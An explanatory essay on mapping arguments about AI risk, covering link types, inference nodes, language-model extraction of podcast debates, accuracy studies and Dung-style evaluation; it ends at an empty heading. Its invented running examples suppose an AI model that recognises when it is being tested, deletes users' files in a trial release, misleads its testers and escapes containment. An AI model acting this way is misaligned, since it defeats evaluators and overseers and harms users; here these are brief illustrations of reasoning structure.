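In one of three demonstrations that Vink and colleagues wrote, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. GroundWork finds 16 items for the claim and 4 against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice, and a clinical trial found no added benefit. The case for the drug needs the warrant that results in mice carry over to people. None of the papers states this warrant, so GroundWork adds it and marks it as inferred. The researcher keeps the mouse results, marks them "questioned", and narrows the claim to mice. The invented argument about the AI model has the same weak point, because it relies on tests in the way the case for the drug relies on studies in mice.

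The researchers also showed GroundWork to four experts they knew through their professional networks: a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, a practising attorney and an immunologist. Each took part in one video session of about an hour, which began with questions about how they worked and continued with a guided demonstration. Vink and colleagues drew three themes from the transcripts:

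- **The experts recognised the parts of an argument but worked in different ways.** The attorney usually starts from a claim and looks for law that bears on it, while the data analyst collects pieces until a picture forms. The immunologist thought that papers in the field followed Toulmin's model. The executive took "grounds" to mean a new stimulus, such as a conversation or a question, which is some way from Toulmin's meaning.
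- **The role of a piece of evidence did not settle how much it should count.** The attorney gives a Supreme Court ruling precedence over lower courts, and the immunologist discounts papers that have not been through peer review. A "supports" link contains none of this.
- **Explicit structure helped the experts point to a particular part of an argument, but some did not want the program to create that structure for them.** The data analyst said that working through documents was also a way of learning to understand them, and worried about losing control.

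The study involved four people and no comparison program, so it can't show that GroundWork improves anyone's reasoning. It does suggest that a label can seem natural to two people who understand it differently. Vink and colleagues report that GroundWork has limited support for conditional claims, which hold only if something else does. This is a serious weakness for AI risk, where many claims begin "if progress is sudden" or "if the model has goals of its own". A map can handle such claims by making the whole conditional one claim and its condition another, and treating them as joint premises.

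### Tests for telling the links apart

Two claims that can't both be true are linked by "contradicts" if one of them must be true, and by "inconsistent with" if both could be false. For example, the claims that AI systems will fully automate AI research before 2030 and that they will first do so after 2040 are only inconsistent, because both are false if it happens in 2035 or never. The claim that it will not happen before 2030 contradicts the first claim. The difference matters in arguments by elimination, because refuting one of two claims that are only inconsistent doesn't establish the other.

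People blur this distinction in everyday language. Argdown's documentation describes a speaker who finds a suit too expensive and one who finds it cheap as contradicting each other, but the code beneath that description uses the weaker relation. The code is right, because both speakers would be wrong if the price were fair. "Alignment is easy" and "alignment is hard" are inconsistent in the same way.

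For an attack, the question is which part of the argument has to go if the objection is right. *AKReF* (2025), a framework for turning texts into argument graphs, includes three types of attack: undermining, rebuttal and undercut. In standard usage they target a premise, a conclusion and an inference respectively. Here they are applied to the argument that the AI model behaved well in tests and so will behave well after release:

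| Objection | Target | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The testers overlooked several cases of bad behaviour. | premise (undermining) | The model will behave well after release. |
| In a trial release, the model deleted users' files. | conclusion (rebuttal) | It behaved well in tests. |
| The model can tell when it is in a test. | inference (undercut) | It behaved well in tests and will behave well after release. |

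"Rebuttal" is a poor label for a link because its meaning varies. Here it means an attack on the conclusion, in GroundWork it can target a claim, its grounds or its warrant, and what Toulmin calls a rebuttal in the earlier table is called an undercut in this one. The label "attacks" is clearer, with the link's target showing the type of attack. The target depends on how fully the map-maker has written out the argument. If the map includes the warrant that models behave in use as they do in tests, the third objection becomes an attack on that premise. Writing out the warrant is worthwhile when people give reasons for and against it. Otherwise, using an undercut is quicker.

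A "supports" link can mean that the first claim is sufficient for the second, necessary for it, or evidence for it. The first claim is sufficient if the second cannot be false when the first is true, and necessary if the second cannot be true when the first is false. If neither condition holds but the first claim makes the second more credible, it is evidence.

Barrett and Baum's fault tree illustrates the first two relations. Its six conditions, which include the possibility of superintelligence, are together sufficient for a catastrophe, and each is necessary. A report that a model misled its testers would only be evidence that attempts to contain an AI could fail. Necessary conditions are easy to mistake for good evidence. The possibility of superintelligence is a weak reason to expect a catastrophe, although its impossibility would rule out the one in the fault tree. "Relies on" differs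 from the other three relations because it concerns whether a claim is justified, not whether it is true.

"Reports finding" and "supports" are easy to confuse because a citation often does both. The test is whether the link would still be correct if the finding were wrong. Suppose an evaluation report states that a model refused all 500 requests for help with building a weapon. The report has a "reports finding" link to the claim that the model refused them all, and that claim supports the claim that the model is safe to release. If somebody discovers that the graders misread 40 of the answers, the "reports finding" link stays, since the report did state that result. The map-maker instead attacks the claim about the refusals, which can then no longer serve as a premise in the argument for release.

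### Why joint premises need a node

The test for joint premises is to remove one and see whether the others still give the same reason for the conclusion. Suppose that four premises bear on the claim that releasing a model will cause no serious harm:

- **A:** The model behaved well in tests.
- **B:** The model can't tell tests from real use.
- **C:** A monitor checks every action before it takes effect.
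- **D:** The monitor blocks harmful actions.

A conclusion might have four premises, where A and B form one argument and C and D form another. Without B, A is a much weaker reason for the conclusion, but C and D are unaffected. If the map only has a "supports" arrow from each premise to the conclusion, a reader can't tell which premises belong together. There are 15 ways to group four premises into arguments, from one argument with all four to four arguments with one each, and the arrows look the same in all of them.

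An inference node for each argument solves the problem. A and B lead to node 1, C and D lead to node 2, and both nodes lead to the conclusion. If B fails, a person or a program can switch off node 1 without affecting node 2. A premise that belongs to two arguments leads to both nodes. An undercut can link to the inference node itself. For example, the objection that the tests covered only short tasks belongs on node 1, because A and B can both be true even if the objection is correct.

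### A minimal set

Three kinds of node and five kinds of link are enough to draw all of these distinctions, though some need an extra claim or a note. The nodes are claims, inferences and sources, with datasets and methods counted as sources.

| Link | From | To | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| supports | one or more claims, through an inference node | a claim | Would accepting the premises be a reason to accept this claim? |
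| attacks | one or more claims, through an inference node | a claim or another inference node | Would accepting the premises be a reason to doubt this claim or step? |
| inconsistent with | a claim | a claim (symmetric) | Is it impossible for both to be true? |
| relies on | a claim or source | a claim or source | If the second failed, would the first lose its present justification? |
| reports finding | a source | a claim | Does the source state this as its result? |

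Premises don't need a "relies on" link, because the inference node already records that the conclusion depends on them. The link is for other dependences, such as that of Whitfill and Wu's estimates on the one-third ratio, and for arguments that nobody has broken into premises yet. To show that a condition is necessary, the map-maker can write its denial as a claim and mark that claim as inconsistent with the conclusion. To show that the premises are sufficient, the map-maker can add a note to the inference node. A "contradicts" link is worth adding only if someone argues by elimination.

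Some vocabularies have labels for relations that the minimal set expresses with extra nodes. *ClaimFlow* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses five labels for links between claims in research on language technology: support, extend, qualify, refute and background. In one example of "qualify", an earlier paper claims that a type of neural network achieves leading results at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a later paper finds that strong models do far worse on the hard cases. With the minimal set, the map-maker splits the earlier claim into one claim that the networks lead on the standard test and another that they are good at the task in general. An attack link then connects the later finding to the second claim only.

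An additional label would save that work but create other problems. Pramanick and colleagues found that computer models often confused "extend" with "qualify", and human agreement was also lowest on those two labels. Rare labels also provide few examples to learn from. Of the 832 links in their data, 57.1% are "background", 5.9% (about 49) are "qualify" and 2.4% (about 20) are "refute". Rarity alone is a bad reason to drop a label, since a refutation may be the most important link on the map. A better criterion is whether confusing the label with another would change what someone does next. Mistaking "agrees with" for "is consistent with" rarely would, but mistaking "reports finding" for "supports" could leave a discredited study counted as support for a conclusion.

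Every label needs a written definition, whichever set a map-maker chooses. Concept Cartography's *Relation types*, which accompanies a concept map about epistemic injustice, has a useful format. For each relation, it provides a definition, space for an example, a list of synonyms, and a note on whether the relation holds in both directions. But its "depends on" covers both "requires" and "is a corollary of", so the label could mark either a necessary condition or a consequence. A test question for each label would expose this kind of overlap.

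Inference nodes are the most work to add. The Dr. Phil example needs six nodes and five links in the AIF, compared with four boxes and three arrows in a rough sketch. Argdown's documentation recommends sketching the arguments before reconstructing them in detail. A map-maker can do the same here by starting with plain "supports" and "attacks" arrows between claims, then adding an inference node where premises support a conclusion only together or where somebody objects to the step from one claim to another.

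## Extracting claims and links from texts

A vocabulary defines what a map may contain, but a person or a language model must still read the texts and decide which claims they contain and how those claims are related. Volunteers do this for the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public debates. A language model did it for Carlsmith's argument in the automated successor to MTAIR. The same steps work for both people and models.

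### The procedure

The example here is the argument that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it from the popular media in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

1. Choose sources from all sides. Academics have defended the idea of extinction risk from AI at length, but its critics have mostly written opinion pieces, blog posts and social media posts. A map drawn only from journals would therefore show one side. Swoboda and colleagues used an editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and a news report about critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru.

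2. Split the text into single claims. A passage contains two claims if a reader could accept one and reject the other. The editorial makes at least three: doomsday warnings fuel a race between nations to develop AI, they weaken calls for regulation, and they let a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. Each claim should keep the exact words it came from. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, coders labelled whole sentences, and the researchers struggled to assess the labels because they didn't know which words the coders had focused on.

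3. Fix the time and scope. "AI today" meant something different in 2023, when the editorial appeared, so the date belongs in the claim. Scope is harder. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "catastrophic" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation. The map-maker should write "human extinction" if the author means that, and add a note if the text leaves it open.

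4. Merge restatements. People repeat each other in online debates, so Clayton (2026), in *Graphical Summarisation of Argumentative Text*, lets one node summarise several comments. Two claims are restatements only if anything that refuted one would also refute the other. The editorial's claim that doomsday talk distracts from present harms fails this test when paired with Thorstad's claim that it threatens to, since a threat may come to nothing. Keeping the original wordings with a merged claim lets someone split it again.

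5. Supply implicit premises and mark them. In Swoboda and colleagues' version, one premise is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment. The other is that if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. They call the argument a "plausible reconstruction" and attribute neither premise to any particular person. A map needs a similar warning on every premise that its maker added. It also helps to add them in a separate pass. The coding instructions in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), a study of how texts argue, forbid coders to reconstruct an argument that the text doesn't make. A first pass under that rule records what the author wrote, and a second can add what the argument needs.

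6. Type the links. Swoboda and colleagues object that ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than talk of extinction does, which attacks the premise about effects. They also object that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. This attacks the if-then premise, so it would still count if the point about ChatGPT were wrong. Coders also need permission to draw no link at all. The instructions in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* offer "none" as an answer and tell coders to expect to use it.

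7. Have a second coder check the result. This person should work from the source text without seeing the first coder's links, because approving someone else's work can hide how little two people agree. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts reviewed nodes and links that a language model had produced. Two of them agreed on 92.1% of 542 items, but their Cohen's kappa was −0.014. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. If two people each approve 96% of the items at random, they will agree on about 92% anyway (0.96² + 0.04² ≈ 0.92).

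### A whole debate, extracted by language models

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the AI risk debate from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, often with AI researchers and entrepreneurs. They first released the study in 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

The models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects on society, then extracted conclusions and premises from the summaries. Each premise has one of five types:

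| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | X is or was the case | A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible. |
| Forecast | X will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually. |
| Causal | X causes or prevents Y | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks by other AI systems. |
| Definitional | X counts as Y | Controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine. |
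| Evaluative | X is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to interaction with AI. |

Three operators connect the premises. A plus sign joins premises that work together, an arrow (⇒) leads from premises to what follows from them, and a caret (^) connects a statement to a judgement of its value. The plus sign and the arrow together serve as an inference node.

Koçak and colleagues gave every task to an ensemble of three models. DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source material and made the final decision. A program checked the form of the output and sent errors back for repair.

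The ensemble extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and 76% of them depended on at least one implicit premise. It marked 42.5% of evaluative premises and 39.7% of definitional ones as implicit, but only about 5% of forecasts. Guests apparently spell out their predictions but often take their values and definitions for granted, so a map-maker who records only explicit statements would miss many evaluative and definitional premises.

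Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. For existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions make 9,222 pairs, and they dropped 40 of these because both conclusions came from the same person. They used the models to check whether one speaker could hold both conclusions in each remaining pair. This tests for "inconsistent with", since both conclusions could be false. This method found a conflict in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, or 82%. The figure was 36.9% for AI's effects on jobs and 25.7% for its effects on human relationships, so many apparent opponents in those debates could both be right.

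The 7,526 conflicts involve at most 193 conclusions, so they represent far fewer than 7,526 separate disagreements. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. All the speakers were guests on one podcast, so they were not chosen to represent all sides.

For each conflicting pair, the ensemble looked for premises that make incompatible claims. It then asked whether each disagreement would dissolve if the speakers settled another one. If not, it counted as a root disagreement. The existential-risk debate produced 12,761 of these. The table gives their average share per pair, with the definitional figures calculated as the remainder:

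| Type | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.1% | 0.2% |

The speakers state many facts but mostly disagree about causes and forecasts. Values matter more in the debate about relationships, where they account for about a third of disagreements. That is more than their share of premises, but the difference is within the margin of error. Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project by Durland and others, in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months, also traced the experts' disagreements to forecasts and causal models. This supports the overall pattern but can't show whether the models judged any particular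 pair correctly.

### From premises to root disagreements

One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

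LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive in small steps, starting with systems as smart as a cat, so engineers can add safeguards along the way. If some systems go rogue, he argues, people can use good ones against them. He adds that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history.

Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. The ensemble joined this claim with the implicit premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Yampolskiy also expects AI systems to modify themselves and interact with malicious people, and he notes that an existential disaster allows no second chance.

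The ensemble found seven disagreements between them, three of which it classified as roots:

| Type | LeCun's premise | Yampolskiy's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually. | AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and interact with malicious people. |
| Causal | People can use good AI systems against rogue ones. | Existential risks allow no second chance. |
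| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. | Existential risks allow no second chance. |

It classified the other four as consequences of the disagreement about the forecast. One of those four contrasts LeCun's step-by-step safeguards with Yampolskiy's demand for bug-free software.

The comparison narrows the dispute. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable and differ over how AI will develop and whether people could recover from a failure. But the premises in the table are compatible as worded. AI could emerge gradually and still modify itself. LeCun could be right about the history of countermeasures even if an existential disaster allows no second chance. Yampolskiy's premise works better there as an undercut, because recoveries from past mistakes are weak evidence about a mistake that nobody survives.

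The choice of roots is doubtful too. If Yampolskiy came to agree that superintelligence will emerge gradually, he could still deny that anyone can keep complex software free of bugs for a century, so this disagreement would remain. Even the two conclusions differ in scope, since a risk can be manageable even if no one can guarantee safety forever.

### What the human check left out

To check the extraction, two doctoral students first extracted conclusions and premises themselves from 30 randomly chosen summaries, then reviewed the 200 chains of premises that the ensemble had extracted from the same summaries. Both students accepted 196 of the chains without reservation, and neither found anything invented. The reservations about the other four were minor, although one concerned a missing conclusion. An earlier version had done worse, with one or both students only partly satisfied with 11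 of 109 chains.

This is good evidence that the ensemble restates the summaries faithfully. Having the students do their own extraction first was a better safeguard than only asking for their approval. But the students did not compare the summaries with the interviews, so they could not have noticed if a summary left out a qualification. The later check also used the same 30 summaries as the earlier one.

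More importantly, no person checked even a sample of the disagreements that the ensemble inferred to see whether the conclusions conflict, whether the selected premises clash, or whether the root disagreements are really roots. It is therefore unknown how many of the 7,526 conflicts are genuine.

For these stages, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, all three agreed on whether a pair conflicts in 86.4% of cases. DeepSeek and Claude both found 74.2% of the disagreements on the final list, but they located only 59.9% in exactly the same premises. Both matched the final decision about what was a root in 72.5% of cases. Models can agree because they make the same mistake, so these figures don't measure accuracy. A better test would have people judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the models' answers, including some pairs that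 the models considered compatible.

### How well people and models identify links

People agree more easily on what the claims are than on how they are related. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three coders looked for claims in 60 sentences from research papers. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders, was 0.80. But in a sentence where one kind of information "complements well" another, one coder labelled the relation "other", another chose "is suited for", and the third chose "is comparable to".

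Language models tend to agree less with human coders on tasks where human coders agree less with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the two on 14 earlier text-coding studies. In the seven where people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the human coders. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A recent model can therefore replace a second coder about as well as another person can, but it won't make coding reliable when the definitions are vague.

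How accurately models identify links depends heavily on the task. One of the easiest tasks is to say whether an argument is for or against a stated position. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 this task with arguments from debate websites and with sentences on topics such as nuclear energy. The sentences could also be labelled "no argument". In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) trained models to label the link from one claim to another as support, attack or neither.

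Finding all the links in a text is harder. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and three other models the arguments of a debate in order, and counted a link as correct only if both ends and the label were right. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds the claims, picks the main conclusion, and looks for its premises and then for the premises of those. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1, and fall when a model misses links or labels or adds false ones.

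| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pietroń and colleagues | For or against a position | 91.9% correct |
| Pietroń and colleagues | For, against or no argument | 78.0% correct |
| Cakar and Kristensson | Support, attack or neither, for a given pair of claims | F1 of 0.81 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Links in short textbook arguments | 80.6% correct |
| Sanayei and colleagues | All links in debates with about 12 arguments | F1 of 0.71 |
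| Sanayei and colleagues | All links in debates with 33 to 39 arguments | F1 of about 0.55 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Links between given claims in medical abstracts | F1 of 0.52 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Links between given claims in student essays | F1 of 0.23 |

The textbook result overstates how well the system performs, because it leaves out arguments in which the system found fewer than two of the right claims. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 16 tasks that involve finding claims and links. The best model, GPT-4.1, had an average F1 of 0.60.

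Models have improved a great deal on Pietroń and colleagues' three-way test, where older neural networks had F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.58 and GPT-5.2 had 0.77. The crowd workers who labelled the test's sentences in 2018 didn't fully agree with each other (their kappa was 0.72). None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. The studies also don't test "relies on", one of the links that a map of AI risk needs.

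A model that scores well on the pairs of claims it is given can still produce a bad map. Cakar and Kristensson's system classifies each pair in both directions, so 50 claims require 50 × 49 = 2,450 decisions. If 100 of these are real links, a model that wrongly links 5% of the other 2,350 adds about 118 false links, more than the number of real ones. About 40% of the pairs in their test were unrelated, compared with 96% in this example. They reduce the problem by letting users compare only claims from nearby sections. This is less helpful for a map of a debate, where many of the important links are between claims in different documents.

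Pietroń and colleagues put the same question to a model in four wordings and took the most common answer, using the model's stated certainty to break ties. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points on the three-way test and 2.8 on the two-way test.

### Typical errors and how to spot them

An invented premise has no basis in the source's wording and is often stronger than the argument needs. One of Pirozelli and colleagues' textbook arguments predicts that a teacher will pass every student because the college's board doesn't want to lose tuition fees. Their system added the premise that the teacher is obliged or compelled to follow the board's directives, but the author may have meant only that the teacher will give in to pressure. A checker can look for this error by weakening each implicit premise and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. It also helps to run the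 system again and be suspicious of any premise that appears only once, since Pirozelli and colleagues found that the output varied considerably between runs. GroundWork's rule that a person must approve a suggested premise works only if that person checks it against the text.

Models also record "supports" when two claims merely share a topic. The most common error in Pietroń and colleagues' three-way test was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument. In *Technical report and scientific publications describing the analysis of PIC case studies*, Baroni, Bistarelli and colleagues had three models label pairs of sentences from the same student essays. Depending on the model, between 3.5% and 26% of pairs were labeled as one sentence implying the other. To test a "supports" link, a checker can replace the first claim with its opposite. If "supports" seems just as suitable as before, the claims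 probably only share a topic.

An attack link between two arguments by the same author may be an error. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) reports that when researchers simply asked a model to label links, 17.75% of the attacks it found were on arguments by the same author. The figure fell to 7.17% when they also used the probabilities the model assigned to each label. Some of these attacks may be real, since people make concessions, but each is worth checking.

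Reversed links are easy to draw because "supports" and "relies on" point in opposite directions. The claim that compute and labour are complements supports the bottleneck claim, and the bottleneck claim relies on it. If someone reverses the "relies on" link, rejecting the bottleneck claim flags the complements claim for review, when it should be the other way round. A quick way to find such errors is to reject a few well-understood claims and see which others are flagged. Another is to read each "supports" link aloud with "because". "The bottleneck claim is true because compute and labour are complements" makes sense, but the reverse does not. Pirozelli and colleagues' system makes reversal less likely by starting from the conclusion and looking for its premises. This depends on picking the right conclusion, which the system did in 92.5% of the textbook arguments.

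Merging claims that differ in scope is harder to notice because the map looks tidy. Suppose one author warns of an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, another warns of human extinction, and the map-maker records both as "AI poses a catastrophic risk". A study showing that AI helps people make a dangerous pathogen then appears to support both warnings equally. A checker can find the error by restoring the original wordings and rereading each link. The study is a good reason to expect an attack that kills thousands, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

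## Working out which claims stand and which need review

A map with hundreds of claims is too large to check by eye. Software can partly check it using the links alone, before anyone assigns probabilities. It can work out which arguments survive the objections to them and what else needs review when a study fails. It can also check whether the claims a reader marks as accepted are consistent with each other.

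In most disputes, new information can overturn a conclusion even if its premises are still true. Deductive logic is not enough to handle this, because a conclusion that follows deductively from some premises still follows when more are added. Sartor's *Argumentation in AI and law* gives an example from criminal law. A court that knows only that the defendant committed an offence and meant to should conclude that punishment is due. If it learns that the defendant acted in self-defence, it must withdraw that conclusion, even though both premises still hold. Lawyers could rewrite the rule each time they find an exception, but an argument map leaves the original argument unchanged and records the exception as an attack on it.

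### Which arguments survive the attacks on them

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, showed how to evaluate a network of attacks while ignoring everything else about the arguments, including what they are about. ("Nonmonotonic" reasoning is the kind in which new information can overturn a conclusion.) Take three invented arguments about an AI model:

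- **A:** The model behaved well in tests, so it will behave well after release.
- **B:** The model can tell when it is in a test, so its behaviour there shows little.
- **C:** The testers replayed real users' requests, which the model can't tell from live ones.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Dung's definitions apply as follows:

- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks another. A and C together are conflict-free, and so is any one of the three alone, but A and B together are not.
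- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and answers every attack on its members with an attack of its own. C alone is admissible because nothing attacks it. A alone is not, because it has no answer to B. A and C together are admissible, since C answers B for both of them.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. ("Extension" is the general term for a set of arguments that a person can accept together under a stated rule.) Here there is only one, containing A and C.
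- The **grounded extension** starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those they defend, and repeats until there is nothing to add. It starts with C, which defends A, and again ends with A and C.

A fourth argument, D, is that the model can spot replayed requests by their old dates. C and D can't both be right, so each attacks the other. There are now two preferred extensions, one with A and C and the other with B and D. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, so the procedure has nowhere to start. The preferred extensions are useful for finding which positions people can defend, and the grounded extension for finding only what is safe from every objection so far.

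Dung points out that the grounded extension can leave out arguments that all the preferred extensions share. Suppose one forecaster says that AI companies will run short of chips before electricity, and another says the reverse. Either shortage would undercut a third argument, that computing power will keep growing fast because it has done so for years. That third argument attacks a fourth, that regulators will have time to catch up. Both preferred extensions include the argument about regulators, since it is defended whichever forecaster is right, but the grounded extension is empty. There are other rules besides these two. A survey by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin covers eleven, so a map should state which rule produced its verdicts.

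### What support links do to the calculation

Dung's scheme contains only attacks. A program can't use a "supports" link until someone decides how objections spread along it, and that depends on whether the supporting claim is sufficient for the other, necessary for it, or only evidence for it:

| X supports Y because X is | Effect of an objection to X | Effect of an objection to Y |
|---|---|---|
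| sufficient for Y | Y loses one reason | counts against X too |
| necessary for Y | counts against Y too | X is unaffected |
| evidence for Y | Y loses one reason | X is unaffected |

Barrett and Baum's fault tree treats the possibility of superintelligence as a necessary condition for the catastrophe. An objection to that possibility therefore counts against the catastrophe too, but an argument that the catastrophe won't happen doesn't count against the possibility of superintelligence. A program that treats all support links alike will get one of these two cases wrong.

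Unsupported claims cause a different problem. Every preferred extension includes any argument that nothing attacks. If the map-maker treats bare claims as arguments, the program will accept "AI will cure every disease by 2030" because nobody has objected to it. The usual remedy is to define an argument as an inference together with its premises, and to accept a conclusion only if at least one argument for it is accepted. The map-maker then has to say which premises can be accepted without an argument.

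The Argument Interchange Format has inference nodes but no rules for evaluating them. In *A formal analysis of the AIF in terms of the ASPIC framework*, Bex, Prakken and Reed (2010) note that critics have faulted this omission, and they analyse the format by translating it into ASPIC, a framework for building arguments and evaluating the conflicts between them. A map in the format needs a translation like this before a program can determine which of its claims stand.

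### The dispute over AI that builds better AI

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online exercise in mapping debates, includes a small map of an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers examined the case for a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. The most contentious step is the amplification premise, roughly that AI systems smarter than humans will go on to build still smarter ones. Four objections count against it, and Chalmers has a reply to each:

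| Objection to the premise | Chalmers's reply |
|---|---|
| AI systems may have no motive to build better ones. | They will greatly value doing so. |
| Each gain in intelligence may bring less than the last. | The proportionality thesis: smarter systems are proportionately better at designing intelligence. |
| People may prevent it. | They are unlikely to keep up the methods of prevention. |
| Resources may run out. | They are likely to be sufficient. |

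The map is built in four steps. The first contains the premise and the objections, and the second adds the replies. The third adds a critic's argument called the complexity brake, the claim that intelligence gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it, which attacks the proportionality thesis. The fourth adds a reply that Chalmers might give, that the brake is just another argument from diminishing returns, so the proportionality thesis attacks the brake in turn.

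The results depend on whether the premise attacks the objections back. The table gives the number of preferred extensions with and without these counterattacks. In both columns the replies attack the objections without any attack in return.

| Step | Published result | Only the objections attack | Premise and objections attack each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four objections | two, one with the premise | one, without the premise | two, one with the premise |
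| 2. Four replies | one, with the premise | one, with the premise | one, with the premise |
| 3. Complexity brake | one, without the premise | one, without the premise | two, one with the premise |
| 4. Thesis attacks the brake | two, with no clear answer | two, one with the premise | three, two with the premise |

Neither choice reproduces all four published results. The stand-off at the start requires mutual attacks, but the reversal at step 3 and the two extensions at step 4 require one-way attacks.

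Step 3 shows why. Nothing attacks the complexity brake, so it stands. The proportionality thesis therefore falls and no longer defeats the objection about diminishing returns. If the objection attacks the amplification premise and the premise doesn't attack back, the objection stands and the premise falls. If they attack each other, a reader may accept either. In that case, a reader at step 4 can even accept both the complexity brake and the amplification premise, because the premise defends itself against the objection without the proportionality thesis.

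That last outcome is hard to defend. Showing that returns diminish gives a reason to doubt that AI systems will keep building better ones, but merely asserting that they will gives no reason to think that returns don't diminish. A one-way attack therefore fits these objections better, and the mutual attack used at the start was a mistake. If the premise has a separate argument behind it, such as Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", that argument may well count against diminishing returns. The attack should then start from that argument on the map, where readers can examine it.

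Keeping "inconsistent with" apart from "attacks" matters in practice because a program should treat the two links differently. Inconsistency is symmetric, so the program should convert it into a pair of attacks, one in each direction, and leave both claims open until another argument decides between them. An "attacks" link runs one way and can be enough to reject the claim it targets. Whitfill and Wu's two findings, that compute and labour are substitutes and that they are complements, are inconsistent. If a map-maker drew a single attack from the first to the second, the program would accept "substitutes" and reject "complements" only because of the arrow's direction. If a map-maker instead recorded a one-way attack as an inconsistency, the program would leave both claims open even when the objection was good.

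### An undercut of the extinction argument

An undercut also runs one way, since it targets a step and the step makes no claim that could count against it. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* includes an example from Müller and Cannon (2022), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, who reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. It has two premises:

- **The singularity claim:** Superintelligent AI could exist, and people would not be able to control it.
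- **The orthogonality thesis:** A system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

The forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* explains that the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are together supposed to imply that a superintelligent AI might have a goal at odds with human existence. Müller and Cannon object that the two premises need different senses of "intelligence". The singularity claim is plausible for general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. The premises don't combine if the word changes meaning between them, and Müller and Cannon doubt that both are true if it keeps one meaning.

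On the map, the objection attacks the inference node. Nothing attacks the objection, so the inference fails. Both premises still stand, but the conclusion has no remaining argument to support it. The program should mark the conclusion as unjustified rather than false, because the objection gives no reason to believe that humanity is safe.

The verdict also depends on the decision to merge two versions of an argument. The reconstruction differs from the Nick Bostrom argument it is meant to capture. Bostrom's version relies on a "singleton", a single AI powerful enough to suppress all rivals, and on the instrumental convergence thesis, that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges the differences but considers the two versions essentially the same. It therefore gives their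 inferences a single identifier, so the undercut applies to both.

If the two arguments had separate inference nodes, the undercut would remove only the reconstructed one. Bostrom's would still support the conclusion until someone showed that the objection applied to it too. Keeping the arguments separate seems safer because they have different weak points. If AI improves slowly enough for several projects to reach superintelligence together, there is no singleton. That counts against Bostrom's argument, but superintelligent AI could still escape human control.

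A defender of the argument can also answer the undercut directly by claiming that the orthogonality thesis holds for both kinds of intelligence. If this reply stands, it defeats the undercut and restores the inference. The dispute then moves to whether general intelligence could be combined with any goal, which is a more useful question than whether the original argument is valid.

### Finding everything that relies on a failed study

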